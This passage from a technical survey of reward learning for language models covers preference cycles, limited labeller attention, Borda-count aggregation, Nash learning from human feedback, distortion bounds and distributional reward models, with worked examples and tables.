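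Go is weak evidence about such conflicts, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Silver and colleagues also imagine an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects and learns to use tools, persuade people and found a company in order to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues find this example alarming, because a capable agent with such a narrow goal might pursue it at everyone else's expense. A list of rewards would reduce that danger only if it included the things the agent might damage, and designers can omit those from a list just as they can from a single reward.

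The stronger practical argument for keeping several rewards is that adding them up loses information. Suppose one medical answer scores 8 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and another scores 2 and 8. With equal weights, both total 10. If a hospital later decides that accuracy should count three times as much, the totals become 26 and 14, but nobody can calculate these from the two tens. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent trained on separate rewards can learn policies for many possible weightings and switch between them when priorities change. Separate rewards also let people reviewing a bad decision see which objective the agent sacrificed.

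A list of rewards still needs a rule for choosing between its entries. If the rule combines the entries for each response into one number, that number is a scalar reward again. A rule applied to the policy's averages can express more goals, and Skalse and Abate outline how to train on one. The developers write a smooth function of average accuracy and average warmth, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy in the direction that increases the function fastest. If the function depends mostly on the lower average, training gives more weight to whichever quality is lower at the time. At any moment the policy is learning from an ordinary weighted sum, but the weights change with the policy's averages, which is not possible with a fixed reward for each response.

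## When comparisons fit no single score

Even if a single number could express what people want, a reward model has to learn that number from their choices, and those choices may not fit any set of scores. An exact test of whether they fit requires only arithmetic on the rates at which people prefer one response to another.

### The cycle test

If every response has a Bradley–Terry score, the log odds of A over B equal A's score minus B's. Around a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the log odds therefore add up to

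$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0.$$

When the log odds of each comparison equal the difference between the two options' scores, the log odds around any loop of comparisons sum to zero, because the scores cancel as the potentials do in potential shaping. If the log odds around some loop do not sum to zero, no scores can reproduce them.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves the converse, that a score exists whenever the log odds sum to zero around every loop of compared responses. In the construction, one response gets a score of zero, and every other response's score is the sum of the log odds along a path of compared pairs from it to that one. Any two paths from the same response give the same total because together they form a loop. The proof assumes that comparisons connect all the responses and that no compared pair is unanimous.

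The table applies the test to three sets of preferences. The second is the set that had a consistent order but no exact score.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum around the loop | What a score can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 88% | 1.0 + 1.0 − 2.0 = 0 | Reproduce every percentage |
| 73% | 73% | 75% | 1.0 + 1.0 − 1.1 = 0.9 | Match every majority, but not every percentage |
| 73% | 73% | 27% | 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 | Not even match every majority |

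Matching the majorities is easier than matching the percentages. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some score can match them if and only if the majority preferences are transitive. In the last row they form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting reward model gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, even though labellers have a clear preference in each.

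The test works only if the data contain loops, such as comparisons of A with B, B with C, and A with C. If labellers never compare A with C, scores can reproduce any percentages for the other two pairs. A typical reward-modelling dataset uses each response in only one comparison, so the test can't be applied to it, though the preferences behind it may still be inconsistent.

### Circular choices by one person

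The psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the classic evidence that one person's choices can be intransitive. A simple rule can produce such choices. Suppose a reader picks the more accurate of two answers if the difference in accuracy is noticeable, and otherwise the shorter one. The reader notices a difference of two points but not one. Answer A rates 8 for accuracy and has 300 words, B rates 7 and has 200, and C rates 6 and has 100. The reader prefers B to A and C to B because each is shorter, but prefers A to C because A is more accurate.

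*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) cites Tversky as a reason to doubt scalar rewards, which force all responses into one order. It is less clear how often people have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this question as a subject of long-standing research and add that a group can have circular preferences even if each member's are consistent.

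### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Xing studies another source of inconsistency, which is that labellers notice some differences more easily than others. The starting point is an economic theory called rational inattention, according to which people gather information only as far as it seems worth the effort. In simplified form, the log odds of choosing one response over another are

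$$\ell = d + a\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the labeller would find after considering everything relevant. The multiplier $a$ measures how much of that difference the labeller detects. The default $d$ covers influences unrelated to that value, such as the answers' order or layout. Xing proposes the formula as a model motivated by the theory, not derived from it.

Limited attention does little harm if there are no defaults and $a$ is the same for every pair, because it then multiplies all the scores by one number. If $a$ varies between pairs, the loops generally no longer sum to zero.

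Xing's central example has three answers whose true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. As an illustration, suppose that B and C are identical except that C omits an obvious warning, so hurried labellers see the difference at once. A is organised differently and is harder to compare with either of them. Xing writes the log odds as multiples of a small number. The table uses 0.4 for that number, a value at which Xing confirms the result, and is based on labellers comparing the three pairs equally often.

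| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Choose the better answer | Prediction of the fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right in every comparison. But the log odds around the loop sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, and they would have to sum to zero for a single score to fit them exactly. The best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B above A even though the majority prefers A.

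Munos and colleagues prove that the best Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the data, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, an average of 60%. B wins only 40% against A but 88% against C, an average of 64%. Because B beats C so often, the fit scores B above A, even though A wins most comparisons between the two.

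For small log odds, Xing shows that the fit is approximately a least-squares projection. It chooses the scores whose differences come closest to the observed log odds, with each squared error weighted by how often labellers compare the pair. With three equally common pairs and Xing's small number written as $\varepsilon$, setting the derivatives for A's and B's scores to zero while holding C at zero gives

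$$2r_A-r_B=2\varepsilon,\qquad 2r_B-r_A=4\varepsilon.$$

The solution is $r_A=\tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and $r_B=\tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$. These differ slightly from the values at 0.4 because the approximation holds only for small $\varepsilon$, but the order is the same.

Collecting more votes on the same mix of pairs would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Comparing A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs would correct it here, but nobody could choose that mix without already knowing the right ranking. Training would also amplify the error. If the reference policy gave the three answers equal probability and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.1, the best policy would give B 77% of the time and A 23%.

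### Close pairs and hidden differences

If labellers choose one answer over another 52% of the time, the log odds are 0.08. The answers may be almost equally good, with a true difference of 0.08 that labellers fully detect. Or the true difference may be 4, and labellers detect only a fiftieth of it but would choose the better answer 98% of the time if they paid full attention. A Bradley–Terry model assigns the same small gap in both cases.

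The dangerous dose that only 40% of labellers noticed is a hidden difference of this kind. Xing argues that such cases matter most for safety because subtly misleading answers are hard to tell from good ones.

A million more votes would establish the 52% to within about a tenth of a percentage point but would not show which explanation is right. The votes determine only $d+a\Delta$, and any values of $d$, $a$ and $\Delta$ that give the same total predict the same votes. Xing proves that if the defaults are unknown, any assignment of true values to the responses is compatible with any preference rates. A larger reward model has the same problem because the missing information isn't in its training data.

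When attention is low, it also takes more votes to learn even which answer is better. Xing derives a minimum number of votes for the simplest case, in which there is no default and the size of the true difference is known but not its direction. If that difference is 1 and the developers accept a 5% chance of error, they need at least 4 votes when $a$ is 1, more than 320 when it is 0.1 and more than 32,000 when it is 0.01.

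When labellers split evenly on a pair because they paid little attention, more labels add almost nothing. Developers might still request them, since comparisons between responses of similar quality are normally the most useful. Changing the conditions would help more, for example by giving labellers more time or asking a pharmacist to check the doses. If the preference stays near 50% after closer checking, it is more likely to reflect a real tie, although the closer check may miss something too.

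### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied the cycle test to public votes from the Chatbot Arena. The items are language models rather than single responses, so each pair can collect many votes. The dataset contains 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing dropped the ties, kept pairs with at least 100 decisive votes and took the largest connected group, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

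The analysis splits the observed log odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder. The remainder accounted for 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log odds and weighted by votes. Some remainder would appear by chance even if a perfect score existed. To estimate how much, Xing fitted the best scores, used them to simulate the votes 2,000 times and recalculated the remainder each time. It averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in only about 0.8% of the simulations (p = 0.008). A second statistical test gave nearly the same result.

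The misfit is real but small by this test. In the example where B overtook A, the cyclic share is 31%. The best scores for the Arena models lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, roughly the loss from predicting 50% for a pair whose true rate is 53.4%. Part of that loss is sampling noise, and Xing's rough correction lowers it to 0.0013 bits, equivalent to a true rate of about 52%. No trio of models stood out, given how many trios Xing examined.

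The result also depends on the treatment of ties, which made up 31% of the votes. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the evidence for an excess over chance weakened to p = 0.06 on the same pairs. It was no longer significant at all when the analysis also included pairs with few decisive votes. Xing attributes this to dilution by many uninformative votes. That is plausible, but a tie is also a judgement, and the finding partly depends on leaving ties out.

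Xing cautions that the votes pool many prompts and many voters, so cycles could arise from the pooling rather than from limited attention. An example from Munos and colleagues shows that policies can form a cycle even when every answer has an exact score and the better answer always wins. Three policies each write answers of three quality levels, equally often: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine possible match-ups. The Arena result is therefore evidence against a single score for each language model, but it doesn't settle whether single responses to a single prompt can have one.

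### What response times add

Other measurements might separate a close pair from a hidden difference if votes cannot. Xing looked for such a measurement in an existing experiment on visual perception. In 31,854 comparisons, twenty-five people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap on every trial. They recorded choices, response times and eye movements.

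People differed greatly in how well they detected the same gap. At the smallest gap, the least sensitive participant chose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. In a preference dataset, where different people label different pairs, this variation could mean that some pairs get more attention than others, which could produce cycles.

A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. When people looked at one bar for a second longer than at the other, the log odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, almost as large an increase as for one step in the real difference. The gaze effect resembles the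 default in Xing's formula, although people may also look longer at what they are already about to choose.

Annotation platforms usually record response times already, so using them would take little extra work. But the experiment did not include large differences that people had overlooked. A labeller who misses a dangerous dose may take as long as one who faces a real tie, or may answer quickly and confidently on the basis of style. The data show that response speed indicates the size of a difference people can perceive, but this does not yet solve the problem of differences they miss.

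### A bias that passes the test

The cycle test can also miss a serious error. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are again 2, 1 and 0, labellers pay full attention, and C has a familiar layout that adds 2.5 to its log odds in every comparison. Labellers choose A over B 73% of the time, C over A 62% and C over B 82%. The log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0. Scores of 2, 1 and 2.5 for A, B and C therefore reproduce every percentage exactly, but they rank C, the worst answer, first.

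Xing notes that any default of this form, such as a steady liking for concise answers or familiar formats, fits a single score perfectly. A reward model trained on such choices would predict new choices well and pass any test based on them. Forcing the Arena votes into scores discarded very little, which weakens the practical case against single scores. But a shared bias gives more reason to distrust those scores, because it can do far more damage than that loss without making the fit any worse.

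### Models that read both responses

One way to handle cyclic preferences is to drop the single score. A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and both responses together and returns the probability that people prefer the first response to the second. Munos and colleagues built one by prompting a language model with a text and two summaries, asking which summary was better, and training it on people's choices. The model's probabilities for different pairs don't have to agree with a single ranking, so it can learn that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

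With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the model's prediction for one pair also doesn't depend on how often labellers compared other pairs. It would learn that people choose A over B 60% of the time, so the B-over-A reversal would not occur.

Such a model can, however, favour whichever response it reads first, in which case its two answers for the same pair may contradict each other. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a General Preference Model whose pair score changes sign when the responses swap places, which rules out the contradiction. The simplest score of this kind gives each response two numbers instead of one. If responses $u$ and $v$ have the numbers $(u_1,u_2)$ and $(v_1,v_2)$, the score is

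$$s(u,v)=u_1v_2-u_2v_1.$$

Three responses spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 then form a cycle in which each beats the next with a score of 0.87, or 70% of the time. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) extends this work by modelling the transitive and cyclic parts of the preferences separately.

On a summarisation task, Munos and colleagues compared a pairwise model with a reward model. Both had 3 billion parameters and were trained on the same 92,820 examples. The pairwise model matched people's choices on 78% of test pairs and the reward model on 76%. The gain is small, as one would expect if most human preferences are nearly consistent.

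### A policy that no other policy beats

Without a score, reinforcement learning has nothing to maximise, so it needs another definition of the best policy. Munos and colleagues define it by competition. Write $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the probability that people prefer a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$, averaged over prompts. The target is

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

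The formula pairs each policy with the opponent that does best against it, then chooses the policy that does best in its pairing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. No other policy beats the chosen policy more than half the time on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with studying this target first, earlier that year.

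In the circle where each response beats the next 73% of the time, the target policy gives all three equally often, as in rock-paper-scissors. In Xing's example, the target policy always gives A, because A beats each of the other two responses 60% of the time, whereas a policy trained on the fitted score would favour B.

The policy people prefer can differ from the one with the highest average score, even when scores fit the comparisons perfectly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that score 0, 2.20 and 0.69. If the policy is unconstrained, choosing by average score and choosing by preference both select the second response. But if the policy must give the first response twice as often as the second, the results differ. Giving the first two-thirds of the time and the second one-third averages 0.73, while always giving the third averages 0.69. Yet people prefer the third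 response to that mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons. The second response's high score raises the mixture's average, but a win in a comparison counts the same however large the gap in scores. This difference matters in practice because a KL penalty also ties the probabilities of responses together, though less rigidly.

During training toward this target, the current policy generates one response and an opponent generates another. The preference model estimates the probability that the policy's response wins, and the algorithm makes the policy more likely to generate responses with a high probability of winning. A KL penalty again keeps the policy near the reference policy.

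A policy that plays against itself may keep cycling between responses without settling. If it often answers A, whatever beats A begins to win and becomes more common, and then something else beats that. Munos and colleagues therefore use a blend of the current policy and the reference policy as the opponent. In a simplified setting where the algorithm can adjust each response's probability separately, they prove that this method, called Nash-MD, converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty.

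### Results and costs

Munos and colleagues tested several opponents on summarisation, using a much larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. For comparison, they used a policy trained on a reward model in the ordinary way.

| Opponent during training | Wins against the starting model | Wins against the policy trained on a score |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy itself | 98.3% | 48.9% |
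| Blend with 12.5% weight on the starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Blend with 37.5% weight | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Blend with 75% weight | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| The starting model alone | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The last row shows the weakness of training against one fixed opponent. That policy beat the starting model in 94% of comparisons but lost 85% of its comparisons with the score-trained policy. The best of several blend settings beat the score-trained policy in 59.8% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues warn against reading this as a fair contest, because the two methods relied on different learned judges and the aim was to show that the approach could work.

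Later work has focused on making training stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that simple self-play converges under certain conditions, but also identifies a possible instability. The paper therefore adds a stabilising step to each update and applies the resulting method, Nash Prox, to language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training on a score is a plain minimisation, while finding a Nash policy requires solving a maximisation and a minimisation together, which calls for more careful updates.

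Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, avoid training the policy. Their method samples 64 responses to a prompt, compares every pair with a preference model, and computes the mixture of the 64 that no single response beats on average. It then samples the answer from that mixture. On 100 prompts from each of three datasets, they measured how often another language model preferred the result to a reference answer, counting ties as half a win.

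| Dataset | Unaided model | With the Nash choice among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% |

On the summaries, this method matched a version of the model fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation. The comparison with the unaided model doesn't show how much dropping the score helped, because choosing the highest-scoring of 64 responses would probably also improve on the unaided model.

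The method also takes more computation: scoring 64 responses takes 64 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 2,016. Errors in the preference model can do more damage too. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss grows in proportion to a measure of how rare responses are under the reference policy, whereas with a scalar reward it grows only with the square root of a similar measure. If the rarest response has a probability of one in 100, the factor is about 100 for the preference model and at most 10 for a scalar reward. A score restricts which preferences can be represented, and when actual preferences roughly fit that restriction, it limits how far errors can spread.

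A policy with a high win rate can still occasionally produce something catastrophic. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that Nash learning cannot distinguish such a policy from a reliably good one, because it still maximises an average. Their alternative gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. They report better safety results with no statistically significant loss in overall win rate.

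None of these methods corrects errors in the labels. In the example of the familiar layout, C beats A 62% of the time and beats B 82% of the time, so the policy that no other policy beats always gives C, the worst answer. Likewise, if votes split 52 to 48 because hardly anyone noticed a dangerous dose, a pairwise model trained on them will treat the two answers as nearly equal. Correcting these mistakes requires judges who look past the layout and check the dose.

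## One score for judges who disagree

Better-informed judges would notice the dangerous dose, but careful judges can still disagree because they want different things or follow different instructions. The reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it gives one score to an answer that some judges like and others dislike. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model. This includes who the judge was, which instruction they followed, what they knew, and any lapses of attention.

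Their main example is an imaginary company that trains a chatbot to help high-school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer, including whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most students, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college. The hidden context is family income. If students stated their income in the prompt, the reward model could learn to score the same answer differently for different students.

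### The fitted score as an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a fitted Bradley–Terry score combines such judgements by a voting rule called Borda count, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response is its average win rate against the other responses. With $m$ responses to a prompt, it is

$$B(y)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z),$$

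where $P(y\succ z)$ is the share of judgements that favour $y$ over $z$. According to the theorem, one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) state a more general version in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of voting theory applied to language models. If developers draw both responses in a pair independently from some distribution, the score ranks responses by their win rate against a random response from that distribution. The survey traces the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

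The proof relies on the fact that the best fit reproduces each response's average win rate, as it did in Xing's example. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so responses with higher win rates must have higher scores.

Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
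|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B scores highest even though 60% of judges prefer A to B. Every judge is consistent, and the majority preferences don't form a cycle. If the developers remove C and fit the score again, A scores higher than B, even though no judge has changed their preference between the two.

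In both rankings, C comes directly below B, as a clumsier wording of B might. B overtakes A because the dataset contains a worse version of B for it to beat. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours. Developers have to choose how to measure closeness, and the guarantee assumes that people's preferences change only gradually as the wording changes. Here, B would still score higher than A even if the correction made B and C share the weight of a single answer, because every judge prefers B to C.

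Whether B's win is a mistake depends on how much each group values each answer, which the rankings don't show. If the majority values A at 10 and B at 9, while the minority values B at 10 and A at 0, then B has the higher average value, 9.4 against 6. If the majority instead values B at 1 and the minority values A at 8, with the other values unchanged, the rankings stay the same but A's average is 9.2 and B's is 4.6. Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, which can be a reasonable way to settle a dispute. Halpern and colleagues also report the usual criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

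Borda count also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to rank B last, B would win only 40% of its comparisons with C. B's Borda count would fall from 70% to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. Paid labellers may have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users who supply feedback might.

### Many small gains against a few large losses

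Comparisons record which answer each person prefers but not by how much. Suppose that leaving the Pell Grant out of an answer is worth 1 point to 80% of students, who have less to read, and costs the other 20% 10 points. The shorter answer wins 80% of comparisons and scores about 1.4 higher. Its average effect, however, is

$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times(-10)=-1.2.$$

If each person in the minority lost only 1 point, the average effect would be +0.6, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank responses by their average value, even with unlimited data.

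Their analysis also shows that the 10 points are lost, because Borda count in effect replaces the value each person places on an answer with that answer's rank among the person's options. An answer that is slightly worse than the rest counts the same as one that ruins someone's plans, because both rank last.

Differing tastes, like uneven attention, can produce a wrong ranking even when every majority is right. In another of their examples, 60% of people value one answer at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For a second answer, 90% of people assign a value of 3 and the rest assign 1. Everyone values a third answer at 2. The first answer has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 and 2, and most people prefer it to each of the others. But it wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while the second wins 65%, so the second gets the highest score.

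Asking people to rate answers in points would record how strongly they prefer one answer to another, and a model fitted to those ratings by least squares would learn each answer's average rating. But people give absolute ratings less consistently than comparisons, and one person's 10 may mean something different from another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

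### When noisy choices reveal intensity

Some of the lost information can be recovered if people choose less reliably when they care less. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, so that someone who values two answers at $u(y)$ and $u(z)$ chooses $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u(y)-u(z))\big)$. The steepness $s$ measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more.

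Under this assumption, students who gain 1 point from the shorter answer often choose the longer one by accident, while students who lose 10 points from it rarely make the opposite mistake.

| Steepness $s$ | Majority choosing the shorter answer | Minority choosing it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 27% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | almost 0% | 58% |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 80% |

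At a steepness of 0.1, the vote goes against the shorter answer, which matches its average effect of −1.2. When $s$ times the gap in value is small, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, so each person's influence on the vote is proportional to how much they care. Above a steepness of about 0.5, the curve flattens for the minority. They already reject the shorter answer almost every time, so caring more can hardly increase how often they reject it.

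The benefit can require a lot of data, since developers need many more votes to distinguish 47% from 50% than 80% from 50%. It also depends on everyone having about the same steepness. If the poorer students answered carelessly, their choices would look like those of people with weak preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues identify another favourable case. If hidden context shifts the value of each response by an independent random amount drawn from the same distribution, then under mild conditions the fitted score ranks responses by their average value. Momentary lapses of attention might have this effect, but family income does not, because it greatly changes the value of answers about financial aid and hardly changes the value of other answers.

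### How much welfare a score can lose

Gölz and colleagues also calculate how bad the result can be. They put every person's value for a response between 0 and 1 and define distortion as the best attainable average value divided by the average value that the trained policy achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the value they could have had. If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

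$$D(s)=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible responses. Nash learning, which trains on pairwise preferences without a score, achieves this bound. A policy that maximises the fitted score with no KL constraint does worse, but its distortion is at most $D(s)^2$.

| Steepness $s$ | Best guarantee of any method | Upper limit for the fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
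| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The argument for the lower bound uses a small minority that values one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The majority values the special answer at 0 and every other answer at a tiny amount. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that its strong preference balances the majority's weak one and every comparison splits evenly. At a steepness of 5, the special answer has about 2.5 times the average value of any other, but the votes can't be used to identify it.

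Limiting how far the policy may move from the reference policy makes the fitted score's worst case much worse, because its distortion can then grow exponentially with $s$. In one example, most comparisons involve an answer that the reference policy almost never gives. The fitted score predicts those comparisons well but ranks the other two answers in the wrong order. The policy cannot move far enough to give the rare answer often, so it gives the worse of the other two. Nash learning keeps its guarantee here because it compares the policy directly with every other policy the limit allows.

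These figures are for worst-case preferences, and typical losses may be far smaller. They still show that collecting more votes of the same kind cannot remove the problem.

### Breaking a unanimous preference

If each response's score can be set freely, the fitted scores at least respect unanimity, meaning that when everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Real reward models cannot set each score freely, because one set of weights scores every response. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study how this restriction affects two basic requirements, or axioms, from voting theory.

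The first axiom, Pareto optimality, requires the score to agree with every unanimous preference. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires the reward model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward model, which scores text by a weighted sum of fixed features, can violate both axioms when trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or nearly any other convex loss.

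A simplified version of their construction uses two features, the number of words of technical detail and the number of words of plain explanation. Suppose 70% of judges value each word of technical detail at 1 and each word of plain explanation at 2. The other 30% dislike technical detail and are indifferent to plain explanation.

| Answer | Technical words | Plain words | Rank for 70% | Rank for 30% | Rank by fitted score |
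|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 | 110 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 110 | 110 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Everyone prefers D to C, which differs only in having a technical word where D has a plain one. But if labellers compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting weights are about 0.0041 for a technical word and 0.0024 for a plain one, so C scores higher than D. The large differences in length between the other answers largely determine these weights, and the one-word difference between C and D has little influence. The reward model could have produced the majority's ranking exactly, with a weight of 1 for a technical word and 2 for a plain one.

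Ge and colleagues give a voting rule that satisfies both axioms by filling the places in the ranking one at a time. It ranks answers higher when they win more pairwise majorities, but never breaks a unanimous preference. They describe their results as theoretical and do not claim that the rule trains better chatbots. The linear model also keeps the features fixed, whereas developers often train the whole network, which can change the features. A more flexible model does not necessarily satisfy the axioms, however. According to Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Hollender and Kraiczy showed that rewards built from polynomials of limited degree still fail both.

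Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each response's linear score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. Only responses that people have already ranked have corrections, so a new response gets just the linear score. Their practical method therefore also penalises mistakes in the linear score. On a dataset that records each annotator's choices separately, it produced 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

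### Predicting a distribution of scores

A reward model can at least indicate where judges disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that it predict a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\tau$, and the chance that a judge prefers $y$ to $z$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{\tau(y)^2+\tau(z)^2}}\right),$$

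where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A second version assigns probabilities to ten fixed score values. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so it need not shrink as the data grow.

They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had instructions to judge half of its comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. In the original data, a reward model could infer the instruction from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 used the same instruction as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

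The researchers then fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B as reward models. To detect hidden context, they calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's distribution. For the version with a mean and a standard deviation, this share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 on the mixture. The ten-value version showed the same pattern, and neither version was given any indication that the labels followed two instructions.

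The safety test used 187 pairs of chatbot responses to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair contained one safe and one unsafe response. The cautious variants in the table rank responses by a pessimistic score, the value that only 1% of the predicted distribution falls below.

| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the unsafe response | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
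|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking responses by a pessimistic score improved safety, but predicting a distribution did not improve it by itself. When ranking by mean scores, both models ranked the unsafe response higher more often than the single score did. An unsafe response to a request for tools to cut down a stop sign is helpful by one instruction and harmful by the other, so its predicted scores are widely spread and its pessimistic score is low. The best model using pessimistic scores roughly halved the rate of unsafe choices but reduced agreement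 on helpfulness by two percentage points.

The experiment tested which responses the reward models preferred, and the researchers did not use those models to train a chatbot. Cautious scoring also penalises anything controversial, whatever the reason. The Pell Grant answer also divides students, so cautious scoring could lower its score further. A distribution shows that judges disagree about an answer, but somebody still has to find out why and decide whose view should count.

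### Separate scores for groups and individuals

If judges disagree because they want different things, developers can give them different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple case with two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average value of 0.5, while a policy that knows each user's type can reach 1.

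A user can belong to several groups at once, for example by being young, poor and a nurse. With 20 groups, training a separate policy for every combination of memberships could take about a million policies, most with hardly any data. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one policy that takes a user's memberships as input. Within every named group, no fixed policy beats it by much in pairwise comparisons. Like Nash learning, the method uses no scalar reward. The number of comparisons it needs grows only slowly with the number of groups, but covering a group that makes up 1% of users takes about ten times as many comparisons in total as covering one that makes up 10%.

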